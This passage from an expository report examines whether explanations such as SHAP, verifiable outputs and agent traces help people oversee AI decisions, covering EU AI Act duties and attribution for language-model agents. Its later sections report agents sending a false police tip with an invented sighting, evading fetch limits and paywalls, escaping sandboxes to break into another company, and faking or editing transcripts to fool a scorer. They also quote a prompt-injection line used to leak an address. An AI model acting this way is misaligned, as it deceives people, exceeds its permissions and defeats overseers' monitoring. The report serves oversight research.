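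SHAP can also help an auditor trace a difference between groups to particular features, once a direct test has found the difference. A person's SHAP scores add up to the distance between the model's output for that person and the average output. The gap between two groups' average outputs therefore equals the sum of the gaps in their average SHAP scores, provided that everyone is compared with the same background data. In the lender's model, the average score for "career break" is −0.5 among women and +0.5 among men, which accounts for the whole one-point gap. In a model with 30 features, the same calculation would show which features contribute most to the gap, although when features interact, how SHAP divides the gap among them is partly a convention. The auditor can then check whether career breaks predict missed payments, and retrain the model without them to see how much accuracy it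 loses.

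## What does an explanation have to provide for oversight to work?

An explanation is most useful to someone who decides individual cases if it gives them an easy way to check whether the output is right. Feature attributions seldom do this, because they describe the model, while the reviewer has to judge the payment, the patient or the loan. Auditors and the people affected by a decision need other things from an explanation, and attributions can supply some of them.

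### From tasks to requirements

An overseer has to notice that an output may be wrong, judge whether it is, and act before it does harm. A fraud analyst can fail at any of these stages. She may not question a payment with a low fraud score, she may have doubts she can't resolve, or she may resolve them only after the goods have shipped. The experiments so far suggest six properties that an explanation might need.

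| Property | Task it serves | How to test it | Do attributions have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the question asked | Judging, mainly of the model | Change a feature, rerun the model, and compare the result with what a reader would infer | For some questions. SHAP divides up the gap from the average but doesn't predict small changes |
| Stability | Judging | Repeat the explanation with new random draws and other reasonable settings | Often within one fixed setup, but not across methods or background data |
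| Independence from the party under review | Judging, when interests conflict | Have an outsider recompute explanations for a random sample of real decisions | Only if the outsider has access to the model |
| Verifiability | Judging a single output | See how well people sort right outputs from wrong ones, with and without the explanation | Rarely |
| A different appearance when the output is wrong | Noticing | Show people explanations of right and wrong outputs and ask which are which | Sometimes, for glaring faults |
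| Low cost of use | Acting in time | Time people on a realistic queue of cases | It varies. SHAP slowed the fraud analysts, but heatmaps didn't slow the factory workers |

The last three tests need people, because the quality metrics that software can compute didn't even predict which explanations people would find clear.

The first three properties matter most to someone who is judging the whole model or has reason to distrust its owner, but they can matter much less for a single decision. If a separate program had drawn the path in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the line wouldn't show how the AI had picked its exit, but anyone could follow it and see that the exit was right. It also wouldn't matter who had drawn the line, because nobody can fake a path through a maze in the way that a bank can choose flattering background data.

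An explanation that looks different when the output is wrong helps people notice errors, but it usually can't show whether a particular output is wrong. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and its explanations look odd for 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. A reviewer who investigates every odd-looking case will examine 30 errors and 95 correct decisions. Reversing them all would produce 65 more mistakes than the model makes alone, so she still needs a way to tell which of the 125 decisions are wrong.

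### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves individual decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer. They count an explanation as successful only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Mazes are their main example, because a path is much quicker to check than to find. Many problems in computer science are like this. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find a way to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each link once. For such problems, the AI can find a solution and leave the person to check it.

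The benefit of a perfect check is easy to calculate. If the AI is right with probability p and the person alone is right with probability h, the person can accept the AI's right answers and work out the rest, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 94%. A person who can't tell which answers to accept could do no better than 80%, by always following the AI. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and gets only 10% right would still raise one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. The formula assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the person, which may well be untrue.

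The same kind of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, people can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI calls a movie review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, people still have to read the whole review, because the reviewer may go on to call the movie terrible.

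Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of them, most of which involved attributions, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three, the pair did beat it, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the pair beat the better of the two every time.

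That split may be less clean than it looks. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable, so hindsight may have influenced them. The successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, so the task may have mattered as much as the explanation.

Two other results are less open to these doubts. On large mazes, the path helped when it was drawn as a line but not when it was written as directions, although the task was the same. The Siemens factory study appeared a year after Fok and Weld's paper, so they couldn't have fitted their theory to it. In that study, the average worker with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI alone, on defects that were probably easy to see.

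Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction about people who must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Seeing a path to the exit the AI chose shouldn't help them much, since another exit might be closer, but seeing the shortest paths to all three should.

### A missing component and a future default

On a circuit board, the check is nearly complete because the worker can see whether the marked component is missing. If the component is there, the worker knows only that this alarm was false, and the board could still have a defect elsewhere. Fok and Weld note the same limit in mazes, where a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

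A loan officer's model might give an applicant a 30% risk of default, with a bar chart that attributes most of the risk to existing debt. Any default would be two years away, and no chart can show today whether it will happen. The officer can check only what went into the prediction, such as whether the debt figure is accurate or whether the applicant has just found a better-paid job. The chart may help the officer decide which figure to check first, but accurate inputs don't guarantee an accurate prediction.

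Fok and Weld think the usual definition of appropriate reliance is flawed because it depends on whether the model's advice turns out to be correct. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and a loan officer follows the model's advice, which is the same for both, but one applicant later defaults and the other repays. By the usual definition, the officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, though she couldn't have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the model. By this standard, a person who is right 60% of the time should follow a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it errs.

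So a lender has to grade the officer's oversight by looking at many of her overrides together rather than one loan at a time.

### What verification leaves out

Fok and Weld accept that people also want explanations for reasons other than checking an answer, and they limit their argument to individual decisions. They leave out auditing, debugging and learning, for which they think explanations may be better suited. An auditor who finds "patient ID" among a model's top attributions learns that the model may be relying on a feature it shouldn't use, without having to verify any diagnoses.

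Contesting a decision is another such aim. A rejected loan applicant needs something to dispute, such as a debt they paid off last year or a feature the lender had no right to use. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An attribution can help here, but only if it is faithful and the lender didn't choose it to suit itself, two conditions that hardly mattered for the maze.

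People may also learn from an explanation and make better decisions later. Fok and Weld think this could happen when the AI is much better than people and its explanations convey patterns people had missed. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's accuracy on new cases after taking the AI away. Faithfulness matters here too, because an inaccurate explanation could teach a doctor a pattern the model never used.

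Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want experts to test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems on that basis, instead of explaining complex models to users after the fact. This checks a system's track record, so it can work for loans even though nobody can verify a single prediction in advance. But certification doesn't help the applicant whose file lists the wrong debt. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

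### Other things a reviewer could see

A model can report its confidence along with its answer. The confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so about 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are correct. A company can test this by grouping past cases by confidence and counting the errors in each group. Suppose a model gives 80 cases a confidence of 90% and another 20 a confidence of 60%. If it is calibrated, each group contains about 8 errors. A reviewer with time for only 20 cases would reach about 8 of the 16 errors by checking the least certain cases, but only about 3 by picking cases at random.

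In the direct comparisons on beer reviews and fraud, showing attributions alongside the AI's confidence or risk score didn't make people more accurate. But confidence can mislead when conditions change. A model that diagnoses patients by ID number might be just as confident in a new hospital, and an attribution could then reveal its reliance on the ID number, which the confidence score wouldn't show.

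Showing the underlying evidence comes closest to what Fok and Weld recommend. A fraud analyst might see the customer's order history instead of a bar labeled "billing email". Two of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list involved trivia or factual questions, which a passage of text can settle. But if the system selects the evidence, it can leave out whatever contradicts its answer.

Counterfactuals suit applicants better than reviewers. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of $45,000 instead of $40,000 would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can confirm it with one query. But the query only shows where the model's cutoff is, so a reviewer still can't tell whether that cutoff is right. Cau and Spano's favorable result on accuracy conflicts with Haag's pooled data.

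Similar past cases may be the best available check on a prediction about the future. If 12 of 40 similar borrowers defaulted, a predicted risk of 30% looks reasonable. The result depends on who counts as similar, just as SHAP scores depend on the background data. In one medical study from the review by Ud Din and colleagues, similar cases helped clinicians resist wrong advice. In an image-classification experiment on Fok and Weld's list, people who saw similar images did better than people alone or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

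No aid has helped consistently. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance, through explanations or other means, helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the studies, so professionals might respond differently.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for overseeing high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. These duties would therefore normally apply to the loan officer's model, but probably not to the retailer's fraud model.

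*Article 13*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organizations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers (the companies that develop the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

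Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 names SHAP, LIME or any other method. Article 14 refers only to "the interpretation tools and methods available". The aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help with Article 13. But a lender that adds a SHAP chart hasn't shown that its staff can interpret the score correctly.

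Article 14 requires people to verify individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

The Act also covers overreliance, which it calls automation bias. Providers must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. This duty is modest, since a reviewer who knows about the tendency still doesn't know which outputs to doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in a day.

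According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, Article 86 lets affected people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An attribution might explain some of the main elements, but it can't explain the system's role because it doesn't show whether the loan officer weighed the score or simply followed it.

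Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, but an amendment that July, available on EUR-Lex, postponed both articles. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Annex III list and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

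Lawmakers granted the delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

The amendment did not change the date for Article 86 because the article belongs to a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can already use this right.

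### Authority, time and incentives

Even a perfect explanation helps only if the overseer can act on it. Fok and Weld draw a parallel with psychologists' research on groups that solve problems together. The group adopts one member's right answer only if the others know enough to recognize it and that member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The law addresses authority most directly. Article 14 of the Act provides for the power to override and stop a system, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An analyst who needs a manager's signature for every override has limited authority, even if the job description suggests more.

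Time to read the explanation is harder to guarantee. At the speeds measured in the follow-up fraud study, an analyst could review about 565 payments in eight hours of uninterrupted work with the score alone, but only about 430 with SHAP charts. A retailer that adds the charts without hiring anyone has to let some payments through unreviewed or rush its analysts, who may then skip the charts.

Incentives can cancel out the benefit of an explanation altogether. Checking has to be worth the effort, as the maze experiments showed, and so does disagreeing. Suppose a reviewer gains one point for a correct override and loses four for an incorrect one, and nothing else counts. If q is the probability that the model is wrong, overriding pays only if

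q × 1 > (1 − q) × 4

so the reviewer has to be more than 80% sure. An explanation that raised her doubts from 20% to 70% would change nothing. A company doesn't need a written rule to create this situation. A manager who asks for a justification of every override, and never of a decision to agree with the model, has much the same effect.

A company can find out where its oversight fails by slipping cases with known errors into the ordinary queue, then asking reviewers about the ones they let through. If the reviewers noticed the errors but didn't feel free to act, a better chart won't help.

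## Can attribution methods explain a language model or an agent?

Attribution methods can show which sentences, documents or tools a language model's answer depended on, and are most useful for tracing an answer to its source. They have been less successful at finding the step where a long task went wrong. Language-model agents often handle such tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reacting to the results.

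### Adapting attributions to text

Unlike a fraud model that takes a fixed list of features and returns one number, a language model takes a text and returns another text. To apply an attribution method, a developer must therefore decide what counts as a feature, what it means to remove one, and which number to explain.

A feature can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Single words often mean little by themselves, and a long text has too many of them to test. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores sentences first and then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. A text of 40 sentences has about a trillion subsets, so the paper's version of LIME makes only a fixed number of altered copies per sentence. With ten copies per sentence, the model runs 400 times. For an agent, a feature can also be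 a tool, an earlier step or part of its instructions. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores blocks of an agent's written instructions to help developers decide which to cut or rewrite.

The software can remove a sentence by deleting it, masking it or having another model write a replacement. This choice matters in the same way as the background data for a table. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. If a complaint reads "The parcel arrived. It was empty," deleting the second sentence turns it into a report of a successful delivery.

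An attribution method can use the probability that the model assigns to its original answer as the number to explain. But many commercial models return only text, so the software has to compare each new answer with the original, usually by converting both into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measuring how similar these are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several such measures and found that they ranked the parts of a text somewhat differently. Two of the text-only measures had a rank correlation of 0.75 on summarization and 0.83 on question answering. The ranking based on the model's probabilities clearly differed from the others.

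Similarity can also miss the difference an overseer cares about. "Approve the refund" and "Do not approve the refund" are opposite decisions, but they share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. An overseer who wants to know why the model approved a refund needs a number that tracks that decision, such as the probability of approval.

### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The Shapley value assumes that a given set of features always produces the same result. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold without that assumption. In their experiments, a model suggested a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and each symptom was a feature. They measured how similar the answer from each subset of symptoms was to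 the answer from the full list.

Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. The similarity is 0.2 with neither symptom in the prompt, 0.5 with the rash alone and 1 with both. With the fever alone, it is 0.8 on one run and 0.6 on another. The calculation uses the fever-only result twice, once to credit the fever and once to credit the rash:

fever = ½ (0.8 − 0.2) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

rash = ½ (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.35

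The scores add up to 0.90, but the gap they should explain is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. If the software had stored the first fever-only answer and used it both times, the rash would have scored 0.25 and the total would have been right.

Naudot and colleagues compared the full calculation, with and without stored answers, to two shortcuts. Leave-one-out removes each feature once and records the change. A sliding window calculates Shapley values for a few neighboring features at a time while keeping the rest in the prompt.

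| Method | Scores add up | Equal features get equal scores | Useless features get zero | Answers needed for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The guarantees about equal and useless features apply only if the measured effects are exactly equal or exactly zero. When answers vary, the wording will often happen to change when an irrelevant symptom is removed, so the symptom gets a small score anyway.

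Storing the model's answers makes the scores add up, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each subset reduces the noise, though the scores may still not add up if the software computes a new average each time. A developer can avoid both problems by storing the averages and reusing them.

Leave-one-out takes little compute but handles repetition badly. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may not change the output, in which case both get a score of zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

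In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, Shapley values computed from stored answers stayed close to the standard values for lists of different lengths. Leave-one-out's agreement with the standard values fluctuated, and the sliding window's agreement was in between. The tests show how well the shortcuts approximate Shapley values, but not whether Shapley values correctly describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

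### Scoring an agent's tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent's tools. The software runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each final response with the one it gave with all of them. A tool scores high if the response changes a lot without it.

The full calculation is expensive. Ten tools have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and because an agent's behavior varies, a developer might run each subset 20 times. Explaining one response would then take 20,480 runs. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) spent $11.36 to run an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks, or about 23 cents per task. At that price, 20,480 runs would cost about $4,650. If the tools can book flights or send emails, the developer also needs a simulated environment to repeat the task safely.

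Sampling reduces the number of runs. Horovicz removes each tool once and then tests a random selection of the other subsets, which took about 130 runs for eight tools instead of 256. But the selection is a fixed share of all subsets, so the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of tools. Testing half the subsets of 20 tools would take more than 500,000 runs. A developer can instead add the tools in a limited number of random orders. For ten tools, 50 orders need at most 452 runs, and quadrupling the number of orders halves the random error.

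In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the scores were sensible. The calculator consistently ranked first for "Calculate (5+6)*3". When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as one for playing music, the expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool came first for six of seven prompts. These were easy cases, since anyone could have guessed the right tool from the prompt. In another test, removing the top-scoring tool changed the response far more than removing the lowest-scoring one. This is only weak evidence that the scores are faithful, because the scores are calculated from the same kind of change.

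A tool score can still give an overseer a useful warning. If the calculator scores near zero on a question that requires arithmetic, the model may have made up the number. But a high score means only that the tool influenced the response, and false information from a tool can influence it as much as accurate information.

The scores also omit much of what an overseer of an agent needs to know. Horovicz notes that they don't reflect the order of tool calls or how tools work together. An agent that reads the refund rules before canceling a booking could get the same scores as one that reads them afterwards. The method also compares only final responses. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger and doesn't mention it, removing the email tool might not change the response, and the tool would then score close to zero.

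Removing a tool also changes what the agent does next. The agent may search the web instead of a database, or give up. The score therefore averages over many hypothetical runs, but an investigator usually wants to know about the run that actually happened.

### Attributions compared with traces

An agent's trace is the record of its steps, tool calls and results. In *From Models to Systems*, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of agents should cover the whole system, including which tools the agent used and how their results affected its behavior. Chaduvula and colleagues tried to show by experiment that traces explain an agent's failures better than attributions do.

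They first tested attributions on an ordinary classification task, deciding whether job advertisements were for IT jobs. When they altered the advertisements slightly, the feature rankings stayed similar for a logistic regression (rank correlation 0.86) but less so for a small neural network (0.61).

For agents, they used TAU-bench Airline, which simulates customer service, and AssistantBench, which consists of research tasks on the web. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and checked it against a rubric of six possible problems. These are the results for the airline tasks:

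| Problem found in the trace | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tracking of state | 53% | 19% |
| Actions didn't match the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |
| Didn't notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% |

"State" means the facts an agent has to keep up to date, such as which flight the customer is now booked on. Inconsistent tracking of state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this problem and 73.5% of runs without it.

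The result is plausible but imprecise. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.2 to 6.3. However, the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The ratio was also the largest of six, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high.

The pattern didn't recur on AssistantBench, where only two of 33 runs succeeded. Inconsistent state appeared in 45% of the failures and in one of the two successes. Unsuitable tools appeared in 48% of the failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues treat this difference as decisive, but even if the problem were just as common in successful runs, there would be about a 27% chance that neither of the two would show it.

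*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives some independent evidence that state matters. It examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and finds that most faults began as wrong decisions or fabrications about the state of the task, typically about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure.

The experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues doesn't show that traces are better than attributions, because it didn't test both on the same task. The rank correlation for job advertisements measures whether an explanation is stable, while the rubric results measure how often a problem accompanies failure. The researchers also applied SHAP to the airline runs, but only after reducing each run to six yes-or-no answers from the rubric. They trained a simple model to predict success from these answers and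 used SHAP to explain that model. SHAP couldn't have found the faulty step, because the six answers don't record where anything happened.

The rubric results don't necessarily show why a run failed either. Agents used tools incorrectly more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so finding this problem in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. The experiment also didn't test whether correcting a problem would have made a failed run succeed.

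### Testing both on the same actions

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They asked 1,041 questions about actions that agents had taken in simulated tasks, and the answer to each was an earlier step in the trace. When an airline agent canceled a reservation, for example, an auditor might ask which policy justified the decision or where the reservation number came from. The policy was a rule about passenger numbers, and the reservation number came from the customer's request. A single importance score for each step would mix the two answers.

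The method compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the part being explained, such as one that doesn't specify a reservation number. It uses small language models to measure how strongly the earlier text favors the real action over the alternative, and gradients to find which parts of the text affect this measurement most. It also gives more weight to text that resembles the question.

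The attribution method identified the right step for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that read the whole trace, did so for 60.4%, but it was slightly better at finding the steps that connected the source to the action. Attribution can therefore compete with a model that reads the trace, at least on this kind of question. An overseer can use both attribution and the trace, since attribution scores rank the trace's parts and therefore require it.

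Finding the cause of a failure is much harder. On failed runs from a benchmark called Who&When, the method identified the exact faulty step 24% of the time for automatically generated agent systems and 16% for hand-built ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got at most 17% and 9% by reading the trace. Random guessing got 19% and 4%, so the method beat it by only about five points on the automatically generated systems. The small models' gradients also can't show what happened inside the agent's own model. Liu and colleagues say their results describe the visible history and don't establish causes.

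In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by looking inside the model that made them. They searched for a single wrong token (a word or part of a word) whose replacement would have corrected the answer, then asked which earlier tokens had made the model prefer it. Only 17% of 300 agent failures had a suitable token. In most of those, the attributions revealed a recognizable problem, often that the model had given too little weight to relevant text. The method doesn't yet handle errors that build up over several steps.

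A more direct test of any diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and see whether the agent succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the situation just before that step, substitutes a better action and lets the agent continue, which is like changing one input to a fraud model and running it again. It also includes a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Comparing diagnoses with human labels can be misleading, since on some existing benchmarks a program that always picks the last step as the cause is right 67% to 96% of the time.

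None of these experiments tested whether attributions help people oversee agents. The evidence that traces help people is also weak. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work with an ordinary trace missed small but important errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

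### Tracing an answer to its source

Attributions suit language models best when the features are passages that a person can read and check, like the encyclopedia sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, developed a method for tracing an agent's action to such passages. Unlike Shapley values, it doesn't average over all possible orders, because an agent's steps have a real one. It reveals the steps in that order and measures how much each one raises the probability of the agent's final action:

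gain of step i = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If an email raises the probability that an agent sends out a home address from 0.1% to 60%, the email's gain is log 600, or about 6.4. The method then scores each sentence in the steps that matter most, both by removing the sentence and by showing the model only that sentence.

In one test, an email contained hidden instructions to leak a user's address, and the agent obeyed. The method picked out the email and the sentence that began "Ignore all previous instructions". In another, an agent answered questions about a memo, and the method found the lines that gave a safe's new combination and a new meeting place. In 94% of cases, its top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had also chosen. But the researchers built all eight test cases themselves. The method also needs the model's probabilities, and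 it gives little credit to a document that repeats information from an earlier one.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from being able to trace claims to their sources. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers expand a citation into the relevant excerpt, and then into evidence from the sources that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, participants made substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims with about as much effort as it took to chat with an AI about the papers. The interface shows source text rather than attribution scores, so the study supports giving people evidence they can check more than it supports any scoring method.

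The citations a model writes into its answer are not attributions, and they can be wrong. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that, for 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked. But scores for whether the cited pages supported the models' claims ranged from 24% to 77%.

Even when a passage supports the answer, the model may not have used it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem: the model may have seen the same information in training and be answering from memory. Removing the document doesn't settle which source the model used. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have used the document at first and relied on memory only after it was removed.

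A reader checking one claim only needs the passage to be reliable and to support the claim. An auditor should also care whether the model used the passage or answered from memory, because a customer-service agent that answers from memory may look accurate until the company changes its refund policy. To find out, the auditor can change the refund period from 30 days to 45 in a test copy of the policy and ask the agent again.

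## What do people need in order to oversee a language-model agent?

People who oversee a language-model agent need to hear about a harmful action before it takes effect, and they need a record that the agent can't alter. Models' written explanations of their own answers are a poor substitute. They are easy to read, but in several experiments they did little to help people find mistakes, and in one they led people to reject more good proposals.

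A loan officer or radiologist judges a single model output, which has no effect until someone accepts it. An agent may take dozens of steps, and some of them, such as sending an email or canceling a booking, take effect immediately. By the time a person reads the final answer, the harm may be done, and the mistake that led to it may have happened many steps earlier.

Small risks also add up. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in a 50-step task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

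### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, an agent running on the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The agent's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a form for tips about the killing. Its instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description of the killer.

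The tip did little damage, because it was marked as spam and no investigator received it. But nobody noticed it for ten weeks. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company notified them on October 7, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports, and called the delay "unacceptable".

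Anthropic searched the log in September, but it could have learned just as much from it in July. Anyone who read the tip would have known it was false without checking any facts, because a language model can't have seen anyone in a street. But the company had no reason to open this log rather than another. An alert for every message sent to an outside organization would have given it one. To prevent the tip from being sent, the software would have had to hold the form until someone approved it.

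A feature attribution would have added little at that point. It might have shown that the tip depended on the street named on the page, but an honest tip would depend on it too. Attributions could be more useful for finding out afterwards what went wrong. The agent had to invent an example task before performing one. Once the task was to send a tip, filling in the fields and submitting the form were competent steps towards a bad goal, so the fault probably lay in the choice of task or in the company's decision to run such a test on live websites.

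Other incidents are harder to spot from the action alone, because each request might look ordinary in a log. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes agents that used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages they could fetch, and agents that worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. An overseer would notice such workarounds more easily if the display marked each time a website or tool refused the agent something and showed what the agent did next. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

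### Old requirements and new ones

Experiments with classifiers suggested six properties that an explanation might need. All six still matter for agents, though most take a different form, and an explanation of an agent's behavior might need two more.

| Property | What it means for an agent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation is right about why the agent took a particular step | Tests by software |
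| Stability | Explaining the same recorded run twice gives the same reasons, although a new run may take other steps | Tests by software |
| Independence from the party under review | Neither the company nor the agent can edit the record | A real incident |
| Verifiability | A person can check an important step against its source and the agent's permissions | Experiments with people, mostly on single answers |
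| A different appearance when wrong | One bad step stands out among many good ones | Inferred from experiments with classifiers |
| Low cost of use | A person can find the important steps without reading the whole trace | A few user studies with agents |
| Timely warning (new) | The alert arrives before the action takes effect | Real incidents |
| Reversibility (new) | Someone can undo the action, or the system holds it for approval | General reasoning |

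The need for faithfulness and stability changes the least between classifiers and agents. In both cases, they matter more for finding the cause of a bad action than for recognizing one. For example, an overseer could have stopped the police tip without knowing why the agent wrote it.

Independence changes more, because the party with a reason to mislead can be the model itself, rather than, say, the bank explaining a refused loan. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated on site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarizes their evidence, which consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents believed that a scorer would read these transcripts, and had researched how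 to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. The record would be safer if the software that carries out the agent's tool calls kept it and the agent had no permission to write to it.

The same incident is the best available argument for timely warning. OpenAI estimated afterward that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person when it flags an action. But it looks for agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The agent that sent the police tip was supposed to have internet access,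 so this classifier probably wouldn't have stopped it.

Warnings are only useful if most of them are worth reading. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each, and five of the tasks include a harmful action. A monitor that catches every harmful action but also flags 1% of harmless steps would flag those five tasks and raise false alarms in about 390 others. The overseer might soon start approving everything.

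Checking only the irreversible steps can reduce this burden. An agent that reads a page or saves a draft does nothing that a person can't undo, so those steps can wait for a later review. If only two of the 50 steps are irreversible, false alarms will interrupt about 2% of tasks instead of 39%. However, it is difficult to tell which steps are irreversible. A search box and a police tip line are both web forms, and an agent that needed approval for every search would be of little use.

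### Written explanations tested with people

Language models can explain their advice in ordinary sentences, which might solve the problems people have with bar charts and heatmaps. Most experiments on these explanations have tested single pieces of advice, not agents, so they show only how people respond to written reasons.

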